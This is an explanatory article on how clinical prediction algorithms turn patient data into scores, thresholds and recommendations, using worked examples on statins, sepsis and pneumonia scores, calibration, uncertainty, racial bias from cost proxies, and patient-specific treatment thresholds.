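# Single scores and multidimensional outputs in clinical algorithms: the arguments and the evidence

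## How a clinical algorithm's output reaches a decision

A clinical algorithm is a rule or model that turns patient data into an output meant to inform care. *Navigating fairness aspects of clinical prediction models* (Chakradeo, Huynh and colleagues, 2025) includes in this category the rule that mammography starts at age 40, risk scores that combine several measurements, and AI models that read retinal scans. Most of these tools produce a single percentage, points total, coloured band or instruction. Critics argue that the output should show several quantities, such as the risks of different outcomes or the competing diagnoses. Judging that argument requires knowing the steps between the patient's data and the clinician's decision, because information is lost at nearly every one.

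### One patient, step by step

A hypothetical 58-year-old woman in the United States sees her family doctor for a check-up. The doctor has to decide whether to offer her a statin, a drug that lowers cholesterol and with it the risk of heart attack and stroke. The relevant guideline is the American Heart Association's *2026 Guideline on the Management of Dyslipidemia*, dated March 2026, which replaced the 2018 cholesterol guideline. It relies on PREVENT, a set of equations that estimate a person's risk of atherosclerotic cardiovascular disease (mainly heart attacks and strokes caused by fatty deposits in the arteries) over the next 10 or 30 years.

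The equations need only a short list of inputs, including age, sex, cholesterol, blood pressure, kidney function, diabetes and smoking. They leave out everything else about the woman, such as her father's heart attack at 49 and her dislike of daily tablets. Her blood pressure has risen gradually for ten years, but the calculator uses a single reading.

Suppose the model gives a woman a ten-year cardiovascular risk of 6%. A younger man who smokes could get the same 6%, and the doctor cannot tell from the figure alone which factors produced it. The model counts a fatal heart attack and a mild stroke equally as events. The percentage also does not show how many people like her were in the data used to derive the equations.

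The guideline then sorts the percentage into a band: low (under 3%), borderline (3% to under 5%), intermediate (5% to under 10%) or high (10% and above). Her 6% is intermediate, which puts her in the same band as a patient at 9.9%, whose risk is about two-thirds higher, but in a different band from a patient at 4.9%.

Clinicians then compare the predicted risk with a decision threshold, the level at or above which they take or advise an action. In its summary of the guideline, the American Heart Association recommends lipid-lowering drugs at a ten-year risk of 5% or more, and calls them reasonable from 3% to under 5% after a discussion between clinician and patient. Any such threshold rests on a judgement, which the patient does not see, about how many people it is worth treating unnecessarily to prevent one event.

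*Lower Sooner* (American College of Cardiology, 2026) recommends treatment to bring LDL ("bad") cholesterol below 100 mg/dL for people in the borderline or intermediate risk band, and below 70 for those in the high band. The 6% risk has then become a laboratory target, and a colleague who sees only that target in the notes cannot work out the original risk.

In the last step, the doctor decides whether to prescribe, wait or order another test. She can consider information that earlier steps discarded, such as a heart attack in the patient's father. How reliably doctors use such information is an empirical question. One obstacle is automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated output, or to miss what it fails to flag, when other available evidence should have prevailed.

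Many tools skip part of this sequence. Software that reads scans may stop at a probability, and a hospital alert may display only the final instruction.

### Scores that clinicians add up by hand

Bedside scores skip the probability. Ruhrberg Estévez, Chiu and van der Schaar (2026), in *Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents*, give the general form. Each of *m* yes/no rules is worth 1 if the patient meets it and 0 if not, and the score is their sum:

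S = r₁ + r₂ + … + rₘ

A patient counts as high-risk when the score S reaches a whole-number threshold. The format is deliberately crude because clinicians work under time pressure and with interruptions. They can remember a short list of equally weighted rules, apply it without a computer and check it afterwards. The paper also cites classical results in which equal weights often predicted about as well as optimal ones.

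A threshold rule ignores how far a measurement lies from the cutoff. For example, qSOFA (quick Sequential Organ Failure Assessment), which an expert task force proposed in 2016 for adults with suspected infection outside intensive care, gives one point each for a respiratory rate of 22 or more breaths a minute, an altered mental state, and a systolic blood pressure of 100 mm Hg or less. A patient breathing 22 times a minute gets the same point as one breathing 40 times. Two or more points should prompt clinicians to look for failing organs, start or step up treatment, and consider referral to critical care. The Society of Critical Care Medicine's *Surviving Sepsis Campaign Adult Guidelines* (2026) recommend NEWS, NEWS2, MEWS or SIRS over qSOFA for hospitals that screen with a single tool. The first three are early-warning scores built on vital signs, and SIRS is an older set of criteria for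 inflammation. Under these guidelines, a positive screen leads to further assessment and is not by itself a reason to give antibiotics. For possible sepsis without shock, the guidelines suggest a rapid investigation first, then antibiotics within three hours if the concern persists.

CURB-65 helps clinicians decide where to treat a patient with pneumonia. An earlier British rule could identify severe cases but not patients who might safely go home. Lim and colleagues (2003), in *Defining community acquired pneumonia severity on presentation to hospital*, combined three prospective studies from the UK, New Zealand and the Netherlands to build a score for sorting patients into management groups. It gives one point each for confusion, raised blood urea, fast breathing, low blood pressure and an age of 65 or over. A total of 0 or 1 favours treatment at home, 2 favours a short or closely supervised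 hospital stay, and 3 or more favours admission as a severe case.

A qSOFA score of 2 means the clinician should look more closely, a CURB-65 score of 2 means the patient should probably stay in hospital, and a PREVENT risk of 6% means the clinician should offer a drug. These meanings come from the guideline or habit surrounding each score, not from the numbers themselves.

### Ranking patients and stating their risk

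Two properties decide whether a predicted risk deserves a place in this chain, and a model can have one without the other.

Discrimination is how well a model ranks patients who have the outcome above those who do not. Suppose a model gives risks of 40% and 15% to two patients who later have a heart attack, and 20%, 10% and 5% to three who do not. Pairing each patient in the first group with each in the second gives six pairs. The patient who had the heart attack received the higher risk in every pair except that of 15% and 20%. The share of correctly ordered pairs, called the c statistic, is therefore 5/6, or about 0.83. For yes/no outcomes, it equals the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which medical papers usually report. A value of 0.5 is what guessing would achieve, and 1 means perfect ranking.

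*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) applies the AUROC to ADNEX, a model that estimates before surgery the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. The data came from 894 women, 434 of whom had a malignant tumour. Matching each of these 434 women with each of the other 460 gives almost 200,000 pairs. The AUROC was 0.91, which means that the woman with the malignant tumour had the higher estimate in about 91% of the pairs.

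Calibration is how closely predicted risks match observed frequencies. If a model assigns a 10% risk to each of 200 patients and 20 of them have the event, the estimate is right for that group. If 40 have it, the predicted risk was half the observed frequency, and if 10 have it, the predicted risk was twice the observed frequency.

Ranking cannot reveal such errors. If every prediction for the five patients is halved, their order is unchanged, so the c statistic is still 0.83. But at a treatment threshold of 10%, four patients qualify under the original predictions, including both who go on to have a heart attack, while only two qualify under the halved predictions, including just one of those who have a heart attack. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing all of ADNEX's probabilities by 100 would leave its AUROC unchanged, although even a woman at very high risk of cancer would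 then fall below the threshold for advanced surgery.

Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, describe a comparison of two British tools for predicting ten-year cardiovascular risk, QRISK2-2011 and NICE Framingham, in data from 2 million patients. The tools ranked patients almost equally well, with AUROCs of 0.771 and 0.776 respectively, but QRISK2 was well calibrated while NICE Framingham overestimated risk. At the 20% threshold then customary for treatment, QRISK2 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, and NICE Framingham would select 206. A doctor looking at one man's percentage would have had no means of noticing the overestimate.

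A model can be poorly calibrated because disease is more common in some places than in others, because patient populations change over time, or because the model is too complex for its data and produces risks that are too extreme. The same paper describes a model for blocked coronary arteries built at 18 European and American centres. In Innsbruck, its risks were both too high overall and too spread out until researchers re-estimated its coefficients on local patients. A model can also err in opposite directions for different groups, which an overall average could partly hide. Chakradeo and colleagues note that the Framingham Offspring score for type 2 diabetes overestimated risk in non-Hispanic White people and underestimated it in non-Hispanic Black people. Yet researchers check calibration far less often than discrimination. *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice* (2026), a review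 of risk models in cardiac surgery, calls calibration the measure that machine-learning studies most commonly omit.

A threshold therefore makes sense only together with the model that estimates the risk. The *AHA GUIDELINES Bundle* (Guideline Central, 2026) explains that the new American cut-offs are lower because PREVENT estimates run about 40% to 50% below those of the older pooled cohort equations, so a 3% threshold on PREVENT includes about as many US adults as a 5% threshold did before. The 58-year-old's 6% would have been roughly 10% to 12% on the old equations.

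### Two distinctions and the claim

Outputs differ in how many quantities they show and in how far they direct the clinician's decision. People often confuse these two differences, partly because the most familiar outputs, a single score and a single instruction, are both short. The table lists the two separately.

| | One number or instruction | Several quantities |
|---|---|---|
| **Describes the patient's state** | A bare probability: "risk of malignancy 20%" | A list of diagnoses with probabilities: "pneumonia 55%, heart failure 30%, pulmonary embolism 5%" |
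| **Recommends an action** | A single directive: "start antibiotics" | A ranked list of treatments, each with its expected effects on survival and side effects |

Outputs further down the table also depend on a threshold, or some other weighing of benefits against harms. With ADNEX, a common threshold for advanced surgery is a 10% probability of malignancy, which means accepting up to nine unnecessary operations for each malignant tumour treated. Researchers who consulted clinicians from different countries arrived at a range of thresholds from 5% to 40%. If the designers of two programs chose thresholds on either side of 20%, a woman with an estimate of 20% would get opposite directives from them, even though both programs had calculated the same probability.

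Reporting more probabilities requires more evidence, since each one needs its own calibration check. It can also help identify patients whom a single number would misclassify. The American Heart Association considers a statin reasonable for some adults aged 30 to 59 whose ten-year risk is under 3% but whose 30-year risk is 10% or more. The ten-year figure alone would not indicate that these adults might benefit.

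The distinction between describing a patient and directing care is less clear than the distinction between one output and several. "High risk" is worded as a description, but staff will reasonably treat it as an order if a hospital protocol attaches a fixed response to it. Comparisons that change both features at once are a bigger problem for interpreting the evidence. If clinicians do better with a list of diagnoses than with a single directive, the comparison cannot show whether the cause is the extra outputs or the absence of an instruction.

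No single text has become the standard statement of the critics' position. In its exact form, the claim under examination is this:

> A clinical algorithm that informs a decision about a patient should show two or more distinct quantities relevant to that decision, without merging them into a single risk score or replacing them with a single recommendation.

The weaker version of the claim keeps the single score or recommendation and requires only that the other quantities appear beside it or a click away. The stronger version holds that the software should neither merge the quantities nor recommend anything, leaving the clinician and the patient to weigh them. By contrast, Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues treat a clinical score as a decision tool from the outset and hold that its brevity makes it usable at the bedside. Evidence that extra figures distract clinicians or slow them down would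 count against both versions of the claim, while evidence that clinicians decide better with a recommendation would count against only the stronger one.

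## What one number leaves out

Combining a patient's data into one number discards information, as critics of single scores often object. Every summary does this, and the loss matters only if the missing information could have changed the decision. Much of what a score discards is irrelevant to the decision. For example, a doctor considering a statin loses nothing when the calculator ignores the patient's blood group.

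### When one number is enough

One number is enough for a decision if any two patients with the same number and the same preferences have the same best action, however much their records otherwise differ.

A probability can pass this test, as an example that Martin, Pate and colleagues give in *A decision-analytical perspective on incorporating multiple outcomes* (2025) makes clear. They imagine a model that estimates the probability *p* that a person has lung cancer, and a doctor who must decide whether to order a CT scan. Each combination of action and disease has a utility, a number for how good that result is for the person. In the example the utility is 50 for scanning someone who has cancer, 5 for scanning someone who does not, 0 for failing to scan someone who has it, and 10 for leaving a healthy person alone. The expected utilities are then:

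Scan: 50p + 5(1 − p)

Do not scan: 0p + 10(1 − p)

At a probability of 10% these come to 9.5 and 9, so scanning is slightly better. The two are equal when *p* is 1/11, about 9.1%, and scanning is better at any higher probability. The person's age and smoking history affect the answer only by changing *p*. A third option, such as a repeat assessment in three months, would add another line of the same form, and *p* would still be enough to choose among them.

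The example works because the utilities depend only on whether the person has cancer. If radiation were more dangerous for one patient than for another, two people with the same *p* could need different decisions. The probability must also be right for people with this patient's data, which is a stricter requirement than calibration among everyone with the same score. Suppose a model gives 10% to a group in which half have a risk of 2% and half have 18%. The model is calibrated for the group, and a doctor who sees only the 10% does best to scan everyone, but one who could tell the two halves apart would scan only the people at 18%.

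A correct recommendation also passes the test, because "order a scan" is all the doctor needs if scanning is best. But to produce it, the designers need to know the patient's utilities and every relevant fact about the patient. The argument from lost information is therefore mainly about how many quantities an output shows. It counts against recommendations only where the clinician or the patient has information the designers lacked.

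### Two outcomes in one decision

Anticoagulants are drugs that slow blood clotting. In people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, they prevent strokes but cause bleeding. Imagine two such patients who each have a 4% risk of stroke over the next year without treatment. The first has a 1% yearly risk of a major bleed and the second a 5% risk. Suppose, for illustration, that the drug cuts strokes by 65% and raises bleeding by half.

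| | First patient | Second patient |
|---|---|---|
| Stroke risk without the drug | 4% | 4% |
| Bleeding risk without the drug | 1% | 5% |
| Fall in stroke risk | 2.6 points | 2.6 points |
| Rise in bleeding risk | 0.5 points | 2.5 points |
| Net gain if a bleed counts the same as a stroke | 2.1 points | 0.1 points |
| Net gain if a bleed counts double | 1.6 points | −2.4 points |

A tool that reports only stroke risk shows 4% for both patients. The drug is worthwhile for the first patient unless a bleed is more than 5.2 times as bad as a stroke, but for the second patient that threshold is only 1.04 times.

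A designer could keep the stroke model and build the harm of bleeding into the utilities. Martin and colleagues point out that this treats the risk of bleeding as the same for everyone. If the designer assigned both patients the average bleeding risk of 3%, the drug would add 1.5 points of bleeding for each. With bleeds counting double, the net result would be −0.4 points for both, so the doctor would withhold the drug even though the first patient stands to gain 1.6 points from it.

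Another way to keep a single number is to print the net gain itself. That figure passes the test for anyone who accepts the weight used to calculate it. But people weigh the outcomes differently, and a patient who fears bleeding more than the designers assumed cannot work out that their own net gain is −2.4 rather than 0.1 without the two separate risks.

Which risks a model ought to produce therefore depends on the decision. Martin and colleagues call the exact quantity that a model is meant to estimate its risk estimand, and complain that developers rarely state it. They sort risk estimands into four levels:

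1. **One outcome.** The lung cancer model belongs here. This level is appropriate if nothing else affects the decision and no other event can prevent the outcome from happening.
2. **Competing outcomes.** A person may die of something else before developing heart disease. A model for deciding about cholesterol drugs should allow for that, and it can report both the ten-year risk of coronary heart disease and the ten-year risk of dying from another cause first. Someone with a high risk of dying from another cause may see less point in a daily tablet.
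3. **A composite.** The model gives the probability that at least one of several events will happen. The example is a patient in hospital with COVID-19 who may need ventilation, need intensive care or die.
4. **Combinations of outcomes.** For the anticoagulant decision, the model estimates four probabilities that add up to 100%: stroke and bleed, stroke only, bleed only, and neither.

A composite outcome is suitable only if the clinician would act the same way whichever of its events was coming. Pooling rare events gives developers more cases to learn from and lets them use a smaller dataset. Martin and colleagues still advise caution, because the pooled figure loses information and is harder to interpret. PREVENT's cardiovascular risk is a composite of this kind.

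The fourth level includes the probability that a patient has both a stroke and a bleed, as well as the risk of each. The table above adds the two effects, which is valid if having both events is exactly as bad as the sum of having each. If a bleed is much worse for someone who has also had a stroke, the doctor needs the probability of both. Multiplying 4% by 5% gives 0.2%, but that is correct only if the two events are independent, and the same patients may well be prone to both. Martin and colleagues recommend methods that model the connection directly, such as a regression with four outcome categories (stroke only, bleed only, both, and neither).

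The taxonomy only partly supports the critics, because a model of one outcome or of a composite still produces one number. It can help developers decide what to estimate, but its examples are hypothetical models, so it does not show whether clinicians make better choices with the extra estimates. These estimates also require good data on every outcome, and Martin and colleagues say that methods for checking the calibration of joint risks still need work.

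### Equal risk, unequal benefit

Two patients with the same predicted risk can benefit by different amounts from the same treatment. Suppose each has a 10% risk of a heart attack, and a drug would cut that risk by 40% in one and by 10% in the other. The first patient's risk would fall by 4 percentage points and the second's by 1. If the drug's side effects are as bad as a 2-point rise in risk, only the first patient should take it. Risk alone is enough to decide who should be treated when the drug's relative effect and its harms are the same for everyone, because the people at highest risk then benefit most. Trial data are needed to find out how often real treatments depart from that pattern.

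Even the word "risk" can be unclear. *Prediction meets causal inference* (van Geloven, Swanson and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes between a patient's risk with no treatment, the risk under current standard treatment, and the risk of an event before treatment begins. Developers often work from records in which only some patients received treatment, and for many published models it is unclear which risk they are meant to estimate.

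The risk a model predicts can be much lower than the risk without treatment. For example, if a group of patients has a 20% risk without treatment and half of them take a drug that halves it, a model built on their records would predict a risk of about 15%. A doctor who mistook this for the untreated risk would expect the drug to lower it by 7.5 percentage points, when it would lower it by 10.

Showing the risk with treatment next to the risk without it would deal with both problems. But it requires much stronger evidence, because developers must estimate what would happen to the same patient with and without treatment, and only one of these ever takes place. Martin and colleagues define all their risks as those without the intervention and leave predictions under alternative treatments largely to future research.

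### Knowledge from outside the model

To combine a score correctly with what they have learned from the patient, clinicians have to know what the score already includes.

Suppose a model gives a patient a 20% probability of a disease, and the doctor then notices a physical sign that is three times as common in people with the disease as in people without it (a likelihood ratio of 3). A probability of 20% is odds of 0.25. Multiplying by 3 gives odds of 0.75, or a probability of about 43%. This is correct if the sign adds information beyond the model's inputs. If the model had already used the sign, the probability is still 20%, and a doctor who raises it to 43% has counted the same evidence twice. A doctor who wrongly assumes that the model used the sign will stay at 20% when the risk is about 43%.

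The doctor cannot tell from the 20% alone which situation applies. A list of the inputs would help but would not always be enough, because the model may have used something closely related to the sign, such as a blood marker of inflammation when the doctor has noticed a fever. The doctor then needs the sign's likelihood ratio among patients with the same input values. If that were 1.5, the probability would rise to about 27%. Textbook likelihood ratios are not adjusted for any particular model's inputs, so even a doctor who knows what went into the score may have to guess.

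This practical difficulty reflects an old puzzle in the philosophy of probability, the reference-class problem. Each person belongs to many groups with different rates of disease, and it is not obvious which group's rate is that person's own risk. Holm (2024), in *Ethical trade-offs in AI for mental health*, illustrates the problem with an imaginary algorithm for diagnosing depression in primary care. In effect, if a proportion *n* of patients with certain features have depression, the algorithm assigns a probability of *n* to any patient with those features. But a particular patient may have other features that make her far more or less likely to have depression than a randomly chosen member of the group.

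Holm suggests that the output could make this step explicit by stating that the patient belongs to a group in which *n* out of 100 people have depression. This wording reminds a doctor that other facts may matter, but it gives no guidance on how far to adjust the figure. The problem is not specific to single scores, since it also affects every probability in a richer output. Developers cannot solve it by making the groups ever narrower. The 58-year-old woman considering a statin could be compared with women of her age and blood pressure, or with the smaller number who also had a father with an early heart attack. The smaller group resembles her more closely, but its rate is less certain because it is based on fewer people.

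### How firm the estimate is

Developers build a model from a limited sample of patients, and another sample of the same size would have given a somewhat different model. Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models*, argue that models should report how uncertain each person's estimate is. In their example, CRASH, an online calculator for patients with traumatic brain injury, gives a hypothetical 54-year-old a 59% risk of death or severe disability at six months, with a 95% interval from 47.7% to 69.3%. The patient is at high risk anywhere in that range. An interval from 8.1% to 89.1% would make it doubtful that the estimate is useful. IMPACT, another calculator for brain injury, shows no interval.

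Developers often obtain such intervals by bootstrapping. They draw a new random sample from their original patients, in which the same patient can appear more than once, and fit the model again. After many repetitions, the spread of one person's estimates shows how much the estimate depends on which patients were in the data. Riley and colleagues did this for models of death within 30 days of a heart attack. They built one model on 40,830 patients and another on a random 500 of them, of whom 35 died. The model built on 500 patients gave one patient a risk of 24%, with an interval from about 8% to 58%. Without the interval, that 24% would look as trustworthy as an estimate from the large dataset.

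Intervals can also reveal that a model has too little data on some kinds of patient. Riley and colleagues cite work by Fanconi and colleagues on predicting cancer patients' risk of needing acute care after starting chemotherapy. The predictions were more uncertain for Black patients than for other ethnic groups.

There is a serious objection to all this. In a one-off choice between treating and not treating, someone who wants the best expected result can ignore the interval. Suppose that treating a patient who would otherwise have the event is worth 9 units, and treating one who would not costs 1 unit. At a risk of *p*, the expected gain from treatment is:

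9p − (1 − p) = 10p − 1

Treatment is therefore worthwhile above a risk of 10%. Suppose one patient has a known risk of 12%, and another is equally likely to have a risk of 4% or 20%, which also averages 12%. The first patient's expected gain is 0.2 units. The second patient's is the average of −0.6 and 1.0, which is also 0.2. Because the gain rises in a straight line with risk, the decision depends only on the average risk, and the doctor should treat both patients.

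Riley and colleagues do not dispute the principle, but they show that standard software may not report the average. The estimate from a fitted regression equation usually ignores the uncertainty in the coefficients, so it can differ from the mean of the bootstrap estimates. In their example, a man wants a prostate biopsy if his risk of cancer is at least 5%. The equation gives him 5.1%, but the mean of his uncertainty distribution is 4.7%, so the better decision on the model's evidence is not to have the biopsy. Such reversals are most likely when the estimate is close to the threshold and the distribution is skewed. A better single number would solve this problem, since the man could be told 4.7% instead of 5.1%.

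The stronger reply is that doctors often have a third choice, which is to look for more information before deciding. Suppose a further test could establish whether the second patient's risk is 4% or 20%. The doctor would then treat only at 20%, for an average gain of 0.5 units instead of 0.2, so the test is worthwhile if its own burden is less than 0.3 units. The same test would add nothing for the patient whose risk is known to be 12%. A tool that shows only 12% for both patients therefore leaves out a good reason to manage them differently. Riley and colleagues give the example of a patient with 60% of the uncertainty distribution below a 5% treatment threshold and 40% above it, which might justify gathering more information first.

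This reply applies to a limited set of decisions. The intervals reflect the limited number of patients in the development data, and a blood test on one patient adds nothing to those data. If a diagnostic test detects the disease equally well whatever the patient's true prior risk, the expected gain from testing and then treating is also a straight line in *p*, and the average is again all the doctor needs. An interval helps when the next step would narrow the estimate of risk itself, such as using a model built on far more patients. Intervals are therefore especially useful to people who decide whether to adopt a model or pay for a larger study. Riley and colleagues list journal editors, regulators and guideline bodies among those who would benefit.

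An interval can also give false reassurance if the model is poorly calibrated where the doctor works. When researchers tested a model of breast cancer recurrence in new data, patients with an estimated risk of 20% had an actual risk of between about 25% and 45%. A narrow interval around the original 20% would have made a wrong estimate seem reliable, so Riley and colleagues insist that calibration comes first.

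Riley and colleagues are more cautious about presenting uncertainty to patients than to professionals. They do not recommend showing it to patients by default, because it can be hard to understand and may cause anxiety, although members of the patient groups they consulted generally wanted to know how uncertain their own predictions were.

### A score that predicted cost instead of health

A score can accurately predict a quantity and still be a poor guide to the decision. The best-known case comes from *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019), which examined a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for "high-risk care management". These programmes offer people with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments.

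The health systems wanted to find the patients who would benefit most. Since benefit is hard to estimate, they assumed that the patients with the greatest needs would gain the most. The algorithm used the patient's total medical costs in the following year in place of need, which is harder to measure. It used insurance claims from the year before and excluded race from its inputs.

Obermeyer and colleagues studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients for enrolment if their score was above the 97th percentile. If their score was above the 55th percentile, the hospital sent background information to their primary care doctors and asked the doctors to consider whether the programme would help.

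The score predicted cost accurately for both groups. At the median score, care for Black patients went on to cost $5,147 a year and care for White patients $4,995. But the score understated how sick Black patients were relative to White patients. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same score.

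The gap arose because the hospital's Black patients generated an average of $1,801 less in spending a year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues point to barriers such as transport and work, as well as distrust and discrimination within health care. An algorithm that predicted cost correctly would therefore underestimate Black patients' needs.

The researchers simulated the effect on enrolment by repeatedly replacing healthier White patients just above the cutoff with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of Black patients among those automatically identified rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

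They also trained three new models the same way but with different targets: total cost, avoidable cost from emergency visits and hospital stays, and the number of chronic conditions that flared up during the year. All three predicted one another's targets reasonably well. The cost model's top 3% of patients accounted for 16.5% of all costs, compared with 12.1% for the chronic-conditions model's top 3%. The racial make-up of the top group varied much more between models than accuracy did. Black patients made up 14.1% of the cost model's top group, the smallest share of the three.

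This gives some support to critics of single scores. Obermeyer and colleagues describe health as multidimensional, with no single precise way to measure it. A count of current illnesses beside the score would at least have let a doctor notice that two patients with the same score were not equally sick. An interval around the predicted cost would not have revealed the problem, because the cost forecasts were sound. But each of the three new models also produced a single ranking. The experiment tested the choice of target, and a well-chosen target can improve a score that remains a single number.

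MLex's *New York officials decry Optum healthcare allocation algorithm as biased* (2019) reports that two state officials responded to the study on 25 October, the date of the journal issue. They wrote to UnitedHealth, whose subsidiary Optum had developed the algorithm, to object to its reliance on past spending. According to the Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm*, the researchers had reduced the bias by 84% in one example by considering more than future cost.

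The case then became a standard warning for developers. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* (2022) uses it to explain why reviewers should ask whether a model's target is an appropriate stand-in for patients' outcomes or needs. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) tests a tool called AEquity on the same problem. The tool's developers compared total costs, avoidable costs and chronic conditions as possible targets, and report that a sample of 1,024 patients, about 3% of the available data, was enough to identify the least biased one.

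A later reanalysis suggests that more information does not always help. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, used artificial data that Obermeyer and colleagues had released, which resembled the original data but protected patients' privacy. They trained two models to predict cost, one on 150 inputs, including demographic details and past spending, and the other on only the 128 that described current health. At every programme size they examined, the model with fewer inputs found more of the patients who would have at least three chronic diseases the next year and enrolled more Black patients.

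Zanger-Tishler and colleagues explain the result with a general rule. If, among patients who are alike on the model's other inputs, a higher value of some input goes with higher cost but less illness, then including that input improves the forecast of cost and worsens the forecast of need. To apply the rule, developers must know something about how the input relates to real illness. They often don't, since they turned to cost because need was hard to measure.

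## Patients' values and the choice of threshold

A score that predicts the right outcome still doesn't determine how high a risk must be before anyone acts on it. That depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be, and people disagree about that. Software that turns a probability into an instruction therefore includes somebody's view of how bad those mistakes are. In 2022 the philosophers Jonathan Birch, Kathleen Creel and Anya Plutynski and the biomedical engineer Abhinav Jha argued in *Nature Medicine* that it should be the patient's view.

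### How values set a threshold

Suppose a patient has a disease with probability *p*. Treating someone who has the disease brings a net benefit B compared with leaving them untreated, and treating someone who does not have it brings a net harm H. The expected gain from treatment is:

pB − (1 − p)H

Treating and not treating are equally good when this is zero, which happens at the threshold:

p* = H/(H + B)

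Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, write the same result as 1/(1 + B/H). In the earlier lung cancer example, B was 50 and H was 5, so the threshold was 5/55, or 9.1%.

The threshold is 10% if B is nine times H and 25% if B is only three times H. For a patient with a 15% risk, with H set at 1, the expected gain from treatment is 0.15 × 9 − 0.85 = 0.5 under the first set of values and 0.15 × 3 − 0.85 = −0.4 under the second. The patient should therefore have the treatment under the first set and decline it under the second, even though the risk is the same.

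Djulbegovic and colleagues add a term for the patient's preferences, which shows how such a difference could arise. Imagine that 40% of people with a disease become seriously ill without treatment, that a drug prevents half of those cases, and that it seriously harms 2% of everyone who takes it. If *w* is how bad the patient considers the drug's harm relative to the illness, the threshold is:

p* = w × 2% / (50% × 40%)

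A patient who considers the drug's harm and the outcome it prevents equally bad has a threshold of 10%, while one who considers the harm two and a half times as bad has a threshold of 25%.

Anyone who knows a tool's threshold can also work backwards to the values it implies and check whether they are plausible. According to *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests*, a man who would have a prostate biopsy at a cancer risk of 20% or more, but not below, considers a missed cancer four times as harmful as an unnecessary biopsy. Stanford HAI's *Dialing in Patient Attitudes* (2022), an article about the *Nature Medicine* argument, suggests a threshold of 90% or higher for a patient who is averse to treatment. That would suit only someone who considers an unnecessary intervention at least nine times as harmful as a missed illness, which is implausible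 for most decisions about a biopsy.

The simple formula assumes that no further test is available. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derives two thresholds for cases where a test is available. Doctors withhold treatment below the lower threshold, test between the two, and treat without testing above the upper one.

Preventive drugs need a different adjustment because the model predicts the same event that the drug is meant to prevent, and the simple formula would count that event twice. Djulbegovic and colleagues compare the untreated risk of the event with the drug's harm divided by its relative risk reduction. Suppose a statin cut cardiovascular risk by a quarter and its harm was as bad as a 1-percentage-point rise in risk. The threshold would be 4%, so the 58-year-old woman with a 6% risk should take it. If her dislike of daily tablets doubled the harm, the threshold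 would be 8% and she should not take it.

### The argument against built-in thresholds

Birch and colleagues' argument has five premises:

1. Many AI tools for medical images first calculate a probability, and someone has to choose a threshold to turn it into a recommendation, such as "recall recommended" above 70%.
2. A lower threshold produces more false positives, and a higher one produces more false negatives.
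3. Choosing a threshold means weighing these errors against each other, which is a value judgement.
4. Patients differ in how they weigh the errors and in their attitudes to risk.
5. A clinical decision should respect the values of the patient it affects.

A programmer who sets one threshold for everyone therefore ignores the values of some patients. Birch and colleagues conclude that developers should either give clinicians the probability or adjust the recommendation to the individual patient.

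The third premise holds even for methods that look purely statistical. *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare* describes a programme that shows clinical teams the number of alerts, the sensitivity and the predictive value at several thresholds. Youden's index is one way to choose among them. It picks the threshold where sensitivity plus specificity is highest. For a well-calibrated model, that threshold equals the prevalence of the disease. Youden's index therefore implies that B is 19 times H at a prevalence of 5%, but only four times H at 20%. A hospital that used it in two wards where prevalence differs could apply very different values without anyone having chosen them.

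The fourth premise is an empirical claim. The range of thresholds for ovarian surgery mentioned earlier, from 5% to 40%, came from clinicians, so it is only indirect evidence about patients. The premise also covers both how people value benefits and harms and how they treat risk, which the formula does not separate. Two people with the same B and H may have different thresholds if one of them gives extra weight to the worst possible result. Djulbegovic and colleagues note that people often depart from expected utility theory, on which the formula depends, and that researchers have developed other versions based on regret.

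The fifth premise is moral, and it is most persuasive when the consequences fall mainly on the patient. A threshold for hospital alerts also determines how staff divide their attention among patients, and one patient's preferences are not enough to decide that.

Doctors used hidden thresholds before AI. A radiologist who reads a mammogram reports whether to recall the patient, without stating the probability of cancer at which that decision would change. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* treats AI as an opportunity to state values that doctors have often left unspoken.

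### Six pathways for breast screening

Birch and colleagues apply the argument to the decision to recall a woman after a mammogram, usually for a biopsy. They compare six arrangements:

| Pathway | What the AI produces | What the clinician does | Are the patient's values used? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | A probability of cancer | Reads the image and makes a recommendation tailored to the patient | Yes |
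| **B** | A recommendation tailored to the patient | Reads the image, then accepts or overturns the recommendation | Yes |
| **C** | A probability of cancer | Reads the image and makes a recommendation without knowing the patient's values | No |
| **D** | A recommendation from a fixed threshold | Reads the image, then accepts or overturns the recommendation | No |
| **E** | A recommendation from a fixed threshold | Nothing | No |
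| **F** | A recommendation tailored to the patient | Nothing | Yes |

The *Nature Medicine* article favours two arrangements and calls for research to make both workable. In the first, the clinician sees the probability and knows the patient's values. In the second, the clinician sees a recommendation based on those values. Of the arrangements considered, only these two use the patient's values and still have a person read the output. Stanford HAI's article presents the authors as recommending only the first, but they also support the second, so they don't object to algorithms making recommendations. They reject showing the clinician the probability without any information about the patient's values.

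Their case against E and F rests partly on public attitudes. They cite a Dutch study in which the general population did not support AI reading screening mammograms without a radiologist. They also surveyed patient-advocacy groups in the United States. Most respondents accepted some use of AI, but only alongside a human reader. Most also worried that a person or an algorithm might hide uncertainty about their scan or manage that uncertainty without considering their values.

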